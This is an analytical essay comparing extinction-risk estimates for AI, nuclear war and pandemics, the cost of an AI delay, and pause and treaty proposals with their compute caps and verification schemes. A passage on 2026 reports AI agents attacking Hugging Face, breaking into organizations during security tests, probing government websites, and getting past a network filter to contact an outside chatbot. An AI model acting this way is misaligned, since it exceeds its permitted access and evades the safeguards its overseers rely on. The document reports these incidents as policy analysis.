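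The specialists' row combines three separate groups, with 29 experts on AI, 13 on nuclear weapons and only seven on biological risk. Williams says that the organizers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, so the biologists are unlikely to represent their field. She also writes that every group thought biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction. That doesn't fit the biologists' own median of 1.01%, which is higher than the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear war.

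Medians also hide wide disagreement. Half the superforecasters put extinction from AI below 0.38%, some of them lower by several orders of magnitude. In Hadshar's comparison of published estimates, the chance of AI causing extinction or existential catastrophe by 2120 runs from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise, and meant them to show the right order of magnitude. Other people's estimates differ from his by more than an order of magnitude. *Critical review of The Precipice* gives reasons to think his figures for AI and engineered pandemics are too high. Lower figures would undermine the book's thesis that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high risk, even if both dangers still deserved more attention than they get.

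*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but neither side moved much. On nuclear war, they mainly disagreed about nuclear winter. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would. Several also argued that even a terrible war would probably leave survivors, because people live in the Arctic and on remote islands that no one would bomb.

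The wording of the questions may affect the estimates as much as the evidence does. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that members of the public in a parallel survey gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among the main study's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities.

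Few newer estimates cover all three risks. Karger and colleagues published in 2025 but used forecasts from 2022. Participants' accuracy on the questions whose answers are now known had almost no correlation with their views about extinction, so it can't tell us whose views to trust. The superforecasters greatly underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to distrust them somewhat on AI, but they could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

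### What would a ten-year delay cost?

Suppose governments delay superintelligence by ten years, and that a safe superintelligence would have ended the danger from pathogens and nuclear weapons as soon as it arrived. The delay then exposes people to ten more years of those two dangers. If the risk is the same every year:

added risk ≈ (pathogen risk + nuclear risk) × 10 ÷ number of years the estimate covers

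By Ord's estimates, a ten-year delay adds about 0.34 percentage points of risk from engineered pandemics (assuming a constant yearly risk that adds up to 1 in 30 over a century) and 0.01 from nuclear war, or 0.35 in all. The delay therefore improves humanity's chance of survival if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.35 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.6%. With a starting risk of 10%, the exact threshold is slightly lower, about 0.31, because the added risk makes no difference in cases where AI would have killed everyone anyway.

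The tournament's estimates cover about 78 years, from late 2022 to the end of 2100. All risks in this table are in percentage points.

| Source | Added by pathogens | Added by nuclear weapons | Total added | AI risk | Share of the AI risk that the delay must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 10 | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0015 | 0.0095 | 0.011 | 0.38 | 3% |
| Specialists | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 3 | 7% |

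The total differs about thirtyfold between Ord and the superforecasters, but the last column varies much less because people who worry more about AI also worry more about the other risks. By any of these estimates, the delay has to remove between a thirtieth and a fifteenth of the danger from AI. That is a small reduction to expect if one thinks ten years of safety research would help, but someone who thinks a ban would drive development into secret military projects could doubt that it would remove any.

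Sources disagree about which of the remaining risks is largest. Ord ranks engineered pandemics first, at more than thirty times the risk from nuclear war. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about six times as likely as a pathogen to cause extinction. The specialists put pathogens first, at a little under twice the nuclear figure, but their pathogen estimate comes from only seven people. An organization preparing for a delay in AI development would spend mostly on biosecurity if it believed Ord and mostly on reducing nuclear risk if it believed the superforecasters. FLI's recent grants fit the superforecasters' ranking better.

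Work on the other risks also makes delaying AI less risky. If better biosecurity halved the danger from engineered pathogens during a ten-year delay, the added risk on Ord's figures would fall from 0.35 to about 0.18 percentage points. A 15-year delay, FLI's minimum, would add about 0.52 points without such work. This is perhaps the best argument for pause campaigners in particular to care about pandemics.

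#### What the calculation leaves out

The assumption that superintelligence would end the other dangers at once is optimistic. If it did nothing about them, delaying it would add no nuclear or biological risk, since people would face the same warheads and pathogens either way. Less capable AI could also still help with vaccines and disease surveillance under a ban that covered only superintelligence. A pause on all large training runs would have a greater downside because it would hold back more of these defensive uses.

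The calculation counts only extinction, and a long pause is much harder to justify from the tournament's forecasts if the goal is also to prevent lesser catastrophes. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters put the chance of one by 2100 at 4% from nuclear weapons, 2.13% from AI and 1.8% from pathogens. A ten-year delay would add about 0.74 percentage points of risk from nuclear weapons and pathogens, so it would have to remove more than a third of the AI risk to break even.

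AI could also make the other risks worse. According to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought advances in AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, or from about 3% to 14% over ten years. A ten-year delay that kept AI below the level the experts had in mind would therefore make that decade safer from pathogens. Such an epidemic would fall far short of extinction, though, and the experts also expected DNA screening and safeguards on AI models to undo most of the increase.

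Finally, risk varies from year to year. The superforecasters put extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.001% by 2030, 0.01% by 2050 and 0.074% by 2100, so they expected most of the risk to come after 2050. If they are right, a ten-year delay in the 2030s or 2040s would add about half as much nuclear risk as the table shows. But they made those forecasts in 2022, and arms control between the United States and Russia has since deteriorated.

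### Expertise, interaction and allies

The claim that expertise takes years to rebuild is strongest for diplomacy. A Russian or Chinese expert who has met the same American counterparts for a decade may speak frankly to them in a crisis, and nobody can build that trust quickly. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* argues more generally that people with the right skills and contacts are more likely to be ready for the next major threat, whether an engineered pathogen or a race to superintelligence, if funders support them now. In 2025 Founders Pledge gave $250,000 towards a new dialogue among American, Russian and Chinese experts. It gave another $400,000 to two institutes studying how governments could end a nuclear war once it has started, which it considers far less well funded than work on preventing one.

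But Founders Pledge does this by paying specialists elsewhere. FLI did the same with its nuclear research grants, and Alan Robock and Owen Toon would still know how to model smoke if FLI stopped paying them. FLI would lose its own judgment about which nuclear projects deserve money, along with the contacts who bring it good ideas. That is a real loss, but much smaller than losing the expertise itself. The premise therefore shows that someone should keep funding these fields, but gives much weaker support for keeping all three within one organization.

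A better reason is that the risks interact. A biologist may know how hard it is to grow a virus but not how quickly AI models are improving, and an AI researcher may have the reverse problem. Founders Pledge paid the Institute for Progress to develop people with skills in both subjects, and the Arms Control Negotiation Academy to teach negotiators about AI. Separate organizations can also share the work, as FLI and the Federation of American Scientists did with *Converging Risks*.

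Sharing the work is harder when a measure against one risk makes another worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an AI ban is an extreme example, but any attempt to force a nuclear power to stop training AI could raise tensions. If enforcement doubled the yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe for ten years, the superforecasters' figures imply an added risk of 0.5 percentage points, about a quarter of what they expected AI to contribute by 2100. An organization with nuclear specialists on its staff is likely to raise this objection before it publishes a demand, while a group that employs only AI campaigners may hear it afterwards from critics.

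An organization that justifies its breadth by the links between the risks may end up working only on those links, as FLI has largely done since 2023.

The evidence on whether the three causes attract the same supporters is mixed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risk and nuclear weapons, so people who worry about one danger may be easier to recruit for the others. But the pattern may only reflect how fragile people think the world is. Many of the institute's experts also came from one community, effective altruism, whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

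FLI's nuclear work may have helped it win over the few nuclear specialists who signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The main nuclear and biosecurity organizations aren't known to have followed them, and FLI found its larger allies by talking about jobs and children. Credibility on nuclear war probably helps an AI campaigner get a hearing from officials without making them accept the campaigner's conclusion.

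### The case for concentrating on AI

AI is the most likely cause of extinction in all three sets of estimates. Ord thought it three times as likely to cause extinction as an engineered pandemic, the superforecasters thought it five times as likely as nuclear war, and the specialists thought it about three times as likely as a pathogen. That is a strong reason to choose AI if an organization cares only about extinction and can do equally good work on any subject. The reason is weaker if the organization also wants to prevent catastrophes that leave survivors, because the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause one.

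It is less clear whether AI is also the nearest risk. The AI experts expected more than a third of this century's extinction risk from AI to fall before 2050, while the nuclear experts expected about a fifth of the nuclear risk to fall before then. The superforecasters expected most of both risks to come after 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe before 2030 at 0.5% for nuclear weapons and 0.01% for AI. Their view of AI depended partly on expecting it to arrive slowly, though. In a later survey, some of them estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Their median estimate was 1%, up from 0.225%. AI has since progressed faster than they expected, so they might well answer differently now.

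The good a grant does depends on the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it the grant removes, so the size of the risk alone doesn't determine where the next dollar should go. On Ord's figures, a nuclear grant has to remove a share a hundred times larger than an AI grant of the same size to prevent as much existential risk. The share has to be five times larger on the superforecasters' figures for extinction, but only about half as large on their figures for catastrophe.

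The tournament organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Hadshar notes that AI received the largest share in every case but one. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second. She suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded at the time, even if they thought it should get less than nuclear risk overall.

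Those answers date from 2022 and may be out of date. FLI alone has since spent tens of millions of dollars, mostly on AI, while the MacArthur Foundation has left the nuclear field. Someone who gave the next $10,000 to AI in 2022 because few others were funding it could now give it to nuclear work for the same reason. The argument for concentrating on one risk needs regular checking, which is harder for a donor that has closed its nuclear program.

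Another argument for concentrating is that a broad message is weaker. Legislators can accept or refuse a single request, but if they hear about four catastrophes, they can agree that all of them are terrible and do nothing. FLI's broad letter with The Elders drew far fewer signatures than its pause letter, but this is poor evidence that breadth weakens a message, because the pause letter came out just after the release of GPT-4 and was news around the world. One organization can also run narrow campaigns on separate subjects. For example, people who watch FLI's advertisements about jobs don't need to know that it has worked on nuclear winter.

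Specialization also helps regardless of the size of the risks, because staff get better at a subject by working on it and outsiders learn to come to them about it. FLI has become much better known since it began to concentrate on AI, though growing news coverage of AI would have helped it anyway.

### Does talk of AI extinction crowd out other concerns?

Critics of the 2023 pause letter complained that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. According to an opinion piece in Undark, the people who build and profit from AI may be leading these warnings because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with present harms. That explanation fits some company executives, but it fits FLI less well, because FLI takes no money from the companies and has asked for halts that would cost them a great deal.

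Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants were more worried about these present harms than about extinction throughout.

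Fabrizio Gilardi, one of the two political scientists, concluded that public debate should not be "either-or", according to the University of Zurich, where both work. His co-author, Emma Hoes, dismissed the warnings on social media as "sci-fi doom", a phrase that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticizes as biased. Her skepticism makes the result more convincing, because she would have had little reason to hope for it.

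The experiments do not show whether AI warnings weaken support for arms control or biosecurity, because Hoes and Gilardi compared AI extinction only with other harms from AI. Testing this would require showing people similar headlines and then asking them about missile treaties or the budget for disease surveillance. Even if people can worry about two risks at once, organizations still compete for limited foundation money and Senate hearing days. Headlines seen for a few minutes might also have less effect than years of coverage.

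Work on one risk is most likely to crowd out work on the others when they compete for money and staff time. FLI's turn from nuclear grants to AI looks like an example, but its budget was growing and could have covered both. Public campaigning about AI may still help the other causes indirectly. The Rome assembly on superintelligence, for example, also gave nuclear specialists an audience.

### Do donors shape the field?

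An organization's choice of causes may depend more on its funders than on any of these arguments. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that the methods of existential risk studies are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. Their main target was the "techno-utopian approach", which defines existential risk by the loss of an enormous amount of future value and relies on the ethical views that one should maximize total welfare, enhance humans through technology and give great weight to the far future. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in a later version of the paper, add that most people do not hold these values and that the approach matches the interests of elites who contribute to the danger.

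Critics object, for example, to Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mostly about people alive now, or about deaths in any large disaster, would give nuclear war more weight than he does. The choice of definition therefore affects which cause looks most urgent. If wealthy donors and the researchers they fund share a definition, their preferences can look like a neutral result.

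Cremer later wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and argued with colleagues about whether funders connected with effective altruism would stop supporting them and their institutions. She wanted the movement to break up its largest funding bodies and give more people a say in grants. Her account is good evidence that some researchers feared their donors, but not that any donor punished anyone. Kemp was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which depended partly on such donors and still published critical work.

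One reply is that democratic control of grants would make the problem worse. Few members of the public know about mirror life or stratospheric soot, so a popular vote would probably send money to dangers that already get plenty of attention. A foundation can take a chance on an obscure idea that will most likely fail. This is a fair defence of independent donors, but it doesn't justify having so few of them. Twenty unconnected funders would leave more room for unusual ideas than three, without a popular vote.

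The Future of Life Institute (FLI) defends its independence by saying that its policy team and board decide its positions, drawing on research and community input. It also denies any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism, the view that people should give great moral weight to the far future. This doesn't fully answer Cremer and Kemp, because a donor doesn't need to give orders to a board that already agrees. FLI wants strong public buy-in before anyone builds superintelligence, but its five directors choose its causes themselves. That difference is defensible, since a company that builds the wrong AI might endanger everybody while a charity that picks the wrong cause wastes its own money, but it still leaves the choice of causes to a very small group.

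Donors can also influence the evidence that organizations use to compare the risks. The funders of the 2022 tournament worried that written debate about deadly pathogens might give someone dangerous ideas, so the organizers put the questions on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens in short surveys instead of the main tournament. Participants in the surveys gave numbers without explaining or discussing them. The worry was reasonable, but the pathogen estimates were the least examined of the three as a result, and they largely determine whether pandemics or nuclear war ranks second to AI.

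## What do the published plans for an AI delay contain?

None of the organizations with a published plan for delaying AI has explained what it would do about nuclear war and pandemics in the meantime. Their plans cover computing power, inspections and legal liability, some in great detail. They mention nuclear weapons and pathogens mainly as precedents for arms control, or as things a malicious person might build with AI's help.

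This section compares five plans. *Policymaking in the Pause*, by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is dated 12 April 2023, three weeks after FLI's open letter. *Keep The Future Human* (2025) is an essay by Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive. In 2026, FLI outlined a "better path" for AI, a global agreement and more resilient institutions in the Pro-Human AI Declaration and some short project descriptions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the conditional treaty that the Existential Risk Observatory had proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a full draft treaty with commentary.

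The table compares what triggers the delay in each plan, which systems it covers, how long it lasts, what would end it, how anyone would verify it, what people would do with the time, and which nuclear or biological tasks have a budget.

| | FLI, 2023 | Aguirre, 2025 | FLI, 2026 | Existential Risk Observatory, 2025 | MIRI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None; laboratories should stop at once | None; begins with a pause | None stated | Safety institutes find an unacceptable risk | None; applies once the treaty is in force |
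| Systems covered | The largest training runs | Training above 10²⁷ operations, running AI above 10²⁰ a second | Superintelligence and certain dangerous designs | Models above a limit the institutes would set | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | Open-ended | Not stated | Not stated | Unlimited, possibly decades |
| Exit condition | Protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | A guarantee that the systems are secure | Scientific agreement on safety, and public support | Not stated | Proven alignment methods, controls on misuse, and a monitored global project |
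| Verification | Monitoring of data centres and cloud customers | Tracking of computing power, limits built into hardware | None in the declaration | Customs data, satellites, inspections | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies |
| Use of the time | Audits, new agencies, liability law, safety research | Controllable AI tools and institutions to govern them | Trustworthy AI and resilient institutions | Not stated | Alignment research, preparation for job losses and concentrated power |
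| Nuclear or biological tasks with a budget | None | None known | None | None | None |

FLI's 2024 position paper supplies one figure that its 2026 texts lack, a minimum of 15 years for a moratorium on superintelligence.

### How much computation is too much?

Engineers count the arithmetic operations used to train an AI model in FLOP. More operations generally produce a more capable model, so several of the plans cap the total. MIRI's team would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Tolga Bilge, who drafted another treaty, would set the limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵, and Aguirre would set it at 10²⁷. Some proposals would apply milder rules at much lower levels. Scholefield and colleagues list a proposal by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Akash Wasil whose milder rules start at 10²¹.

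Aguirre's example also limits the speed of running a model to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the limit equals about 100,000 of these chips running at full speed. Those chips would use up the training allowance in just under four months.

Companies could easily evade a cap on computation by reaching a forbidden level in several permitted steps, so Aguirre wrote rules for what counts toward it. A company that adapts an existing model has to add the computation that went into the original. A company that trains a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, has to count the computation for both. Trials that people examine and reject don't count, however, so a laboratory could run many experiments just under the limit and keep the best result.

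Scher and colleagues set a much lower cap because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. Developers could keep running existing models but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to each. Any new training run above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. No one could train a new equivalent of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Aguirre's cap would allow a training run 250 times that size.

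A fixed cap on computation weakens as algorithms improve. According to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that pace, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. Over the 15 years that FLI has asked for, a fixed cap would stop very little unless governments kept lowering it or algorithms stopped improving. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on more capable general AI as well. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limiting only chips would let capabilities grow through better software. They also worry about sudden jumps like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone delivered about two years' worth of normal progress.

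Aguirre also relies on liability, which doesn't depend on choosing the right number. Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage its product does even if it was not careless. Keep The Future Human proposes this for developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. Developers of systems that are narrow, weak or unable to act on their own would face ordinary liability, which would give companies a reason to build those instead. FLI's 2023 brief was broader, proposing strict liability for developers of any general-purpose AI system and shared liability for companies that deploy a system with the developer's permission.

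Because no court could compensate anyone for human extinction, liability would have to work beforehand, by making insurers and investors put a price on the danger. That might restrain a company that needs outside money, but would do little to restrain an army or a government.

### Who would start the delay, and who would end it?

Under the Existential Risk Observatory's proposed treaty, national AI safety institutes would set a threshold for training computation and test every model above it at intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. The original proposal, published in Time, built on "if-then commitments", promises that take effect when testers find a specified dangerous ability. The Observatory wanted the rules in place early because one technical breakthrough might shorten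 the remaining work to a few months of training.

Scholefield and colleagues leave open whether a developer must stop when its test results are unclear. They write that institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would stop the developer. They then write that governments should pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which would let the developer continue. Existential Risk Observatory's announcement, *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out*, describes only the second rule.

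Tests of AI models are likely to give unclear results. As Scholefield and colleagues explain, a small change to a prompt can change a model's score, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. One remedy would be to make developers prove that their systems are safe, as nuclear regulators require of operators. Scholefield and colleagues would let institutes ask for such a "safety case" but would not require one.

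Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that governments need to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, without waiting for a test result, because once one exists they would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. They add that a later ban would be harder to verify because chips are spreading and states may start building secret data centres.

This is the best argument for acting now, and MIRI's case depends on it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on which the draft treaty is based, is mostly about the danger. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) distinguishes two further claims that a government would have to accept: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that countries must adopt it now. The book argues for both far less fully than it argues for the danger.

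Ending a delay is at least as hard as starting one. MIRI's team suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment research (work on making AI pursue intended goals) has a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or concentrated power. The team thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and notes that governments could end a long pause early.

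The draft specifies who would decide when the delay ends, whereas FLI has never said who would judge scientific consensus and public support. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, so either country could keep the ban in force for everyone by refusing to change it. All parties would meet every three years to review the treaty, but only the council could amend it. Other countries would have little say in when the delay ended, even though MIRI's team wants almost every state to join. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, after giving up its large chip clusters or making them permanently unusable.

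The Observatory's treaty has no stated duration or exit condition. Presumably a company could resume once it changed its model enough to satisfy the testers, so the treaty would produce many separate delays instead of one for the whole industry. Each delay might last a few weeks, so nobody could plan a long program of other work around it.

### Could anyone enforce it?

Many sceptics think no government could enforce a pause, because software is easy to copy and hide, anyone who cheated would gain a lead over those who complied, and no authority can compel the United States or China. If they are right, a pause would mainly restrain careful developers.

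Supporters usually answer that hardware is much easier to control than software. Keep The Future Human makes this case for hard limits on computation, which inspectors could check without predicting what a model might do. MIRI's draft would require anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. Running at full speed, 16 of these chips would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit but about a week to reach 10²², where monitoring is supposed to begin. Someone could still link several small clusters, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a fast network or work on the same task.

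Inspectors would first have to find the existing chips. Monitoring only new ones would leave a large stock unwatched, and owners with something to hide would not register theirs. Scher and colleagues would search for chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tips from employees. Relatively few people can do frontier AI research, perhaps 5,000 of them at the top companies, so a secret project would have to recruit from a small group. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

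Under MIRI's draft, inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of the executive council, so the United States and China, where enforcement matters most, could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI's team used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would keep checking independently, which helps, but they could not legally enter a suspicious building.

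In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that verification is difficult, particularly when inspectors have to distinguish harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. The same chips can run a hospital's existing chatbot and later train a new model. MIRI's team would place inspectors in data centres until engineers have developed tamper-resistant controls on the chips themselves.

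If a country broke the rules, others would begin with sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows cyber-attacks and military strikes on AI hardware, and commits parties not to treat a proportionate strike as an act of aggression. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iraq and on Iran's nuclear facilities as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, and the response they describe is sanctions, which did not stop it. A promise not to retaliate would be very hard to keep if the target were a data centre in Russia or the United States, and it isn't clear that the draft would work without that promise.

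Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal, so they don't consider a treaty that merely reduces cheating to be enough. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that extra safety research would help a lot, could accept an imperfect treaty. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A pause that both countries kept but did not enforce elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. Either might be worth having if people used the time well.

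MIRI's team concedes that neither government is worried enough to sign. It sketches gradual steps, starting with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to launch an AI-driven cyber-attack on power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. The governments would then set up direct lines between officials and make confidential yearly disclosures about major AI systems and data centres. These steps would be useful even if they never led to a ban.

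### What the laboratories stopped in 2026

Two months after its open letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". The closest thing to a pause in practice came three years later, when OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their training after security failures.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the models it was preparing to deploy. The halt lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

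After its models broke into three organizations during badly configured security tests, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It explained these steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing products. Anthropic released a new Claude model on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

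A wider pause followed later that month. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would do so once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI, which wants to resume, will itself judge whether it has met that condition.

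These pauses are evidence that a company can interrupt expensive training when its own systems alarm it. They are much weaker evidence that a general pause is possible, because each company chose what to stop, rivals could carry on, and neither company had to prove to a competitor that its chips were idle. The companies also used the time to repair security, which is a smaller job than making superintelligence safe.

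No multi-cause organization is known to have changed its nuclear or biological program because of the pauses. After them, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) became more involved in AI. By its own account, it announced a litigation hub in early September, held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, and filed a brief in the *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI. In late November its four newest policy papers, dated April to July, all concerned AI, covering legal personhood, child safety, liability for catastrophes and the EU's AI Act. FLI had little reason to do otherwise, because a few weeks without some training runs barely changes when dangerous AI might arrive.

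### What would people do with the time?

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2023 brief contains the most practical list of tasks. FLI asked governments to require independent audits before the release of powerful systems, and to give companies access to large amounts of computing power only after a risk assessment. It also called for new national agencies, measures against model theft, and labels for AI-generated content. It wanted governments to spend at least 25% of any national AI laboratory's resources on technical safety research. To show that this research was neglected, FLI cited an estimate of about 100 full-time safety researchers in the world, at a time when private investors were putting nearly $100 billion a year into AI.

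FLI argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while governments worked on these tasks. Governments could do most of them without a pause, and FLI proposed them to policymakers whether or not the laboratories stopped.

Aguirre has thought more about what to build during a delay. In *Close the Gates* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, he reasoned that if some benefits required superhuman systems, humanity could decide later to develop them carefully. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he proposes building many other kinds of AI as tools under human control, along with institutions to govern them. Such tools might help with vaccine design or disease surveillance, but he has not proposed a pandemic program to go with them.

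The 2026 projects of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) are vaguer. Its global agreement should spread the benefits of AI and reduce risks that cross borders, but the description leaves out which countries would sign first, what they would stop doing and for how long. FLI's *Building Resilient Futures* calls for "a fundamental shift from reactive to proactive thinking". An accompanying photograph shows workers on an aquaponic farm, which raises fish and vegetables together. Growing food indoors would be useful in a nuclear winter, but FLI does not make that connection.

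The other plans mention nuclear and biological danger only briefly. FLI's brief proposes that auditors check whether AI systems for medical research could create new pathogens, and it cites the ban on biological weapons as proof that governments can restrain a technology. MIRI's team recommends that the United States and China agree on standards for testing whether AI models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also recommends hotlines between the two governments for AI emergencies, which might help in a nuclear crisis too. None of these measures has a budget, and all of them concern what AI might do, so natural outbreaks and false alarms from old radar would be outside their scope.

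It would be unreasonable to expect MIRI or the Observatory to fill the gap, because they wrote proposed treaties for governments, neither runs a nuclear or biological program, and specialists elsewhere work on those subjects. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has no position on a pause, so it has no particular reason to plan for one. FLI has more reason to fill the gap because it campaigns for a long delay and lists nuclear war among its current concerns.

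FLI has no public plan for nuclear and biological risk during a delay. Its directors may have discussed one privately, and a charity has no duty to publish its strategy or its advice to officials. But a funded plan should produce public evidence, such as a call for proposals or a job advertisement, and FLI's last such call was for the nuclear research grants it awarded in 2023. Outsiders could not tell whether FLI has an unpublished, unfunded plan. If it does, publishing even two pages would let other funders see what FLI expects them to cover.

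### An illustration: moving a tenth of FLI's grants

If FLI moved a tenth of its 2025 grant spending of $26.7 million to nuclear research, which it has not proposed, that research would receive about $2.7 million a year. FLI's earlier nuclear program probably cost between $3.0 million and $4.1 million over three years, or $1.0 million to $1.4 million a year, so the new rate would be roughly double. The remaining $24 million would still be more than three times FLI's total grants in 2024.

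The result depends heavily on the year. A tenth of the 2024 grants would have been about $0.7 million, less than the nuclear program's annual cost. Researchers who hire staff for three years need steadier support, so a fixed sum would be more useful to them than a percentage.

At the size of Carnegie's recent nuclear grants, $2.7 million would pay for between three and nine projects a year. It would not all have to go to climate models, and some of the best uses would help against pandemics or other disasters as well:

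- **Food resilience.** FLI's grantees are estimating how much food a nuclear war would destroy. Other researchers study how to replace it, for example with cold-tolerant crops, simple greenhouses, seaweed, or sugar that converted paper mills could make from wood. Small trials would show which of these farmers and factories could expand quickly. Governments could use the same methods after a large volcanic eruption.
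- **Early warning of pathogens.** Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in sewage and look for anything that is spreading unusually fast, including a virus nobody has seen before. A few million dollars would not build a national system, but could pay for a pilot in several cities. For biological threats that involve AI, Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, published measures from a workshop held by RAND, an American research institute, and Helena. The workshop's organizers attached preliminary roadmaps and responsibilities to them, so a funder could start there.
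- **Crisis communication.** Leaders of nuclear states may need to talk after an attack has damaged ordinary networks. Philanthropists can pay engineers to design a simple, robust link, and pay former officials to work out procedures, though only governments can install and use it.

Of the three, crop trials are the easiest for a private funder to do alone, because they need no government's permission. Sewage monitoring needs cities to cooperate, and a hotline needs at least two governments that want to talk. A funder preparing for an uncertain delay might therefore start with crop trials.

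A reasonable argument against moving the money is that, if AI is by far the largest risk, the grants FLI would have to cancel may matter more than the ones it would add. This argument is strongest if FLI could find ten equally good AI grants, which no grant-maker can count on. FLI's AI grants grew so quickly in 2025 that the last tenth probably went to weaker projects than the first.

FLI would also have to call for proposals before a delay began. Its nuclear grants took about a year to go from the call to the first planned payments. At that pace, if FLI issued a call on the first day of a moratorium, a three-year project could not finish until the fourth year.
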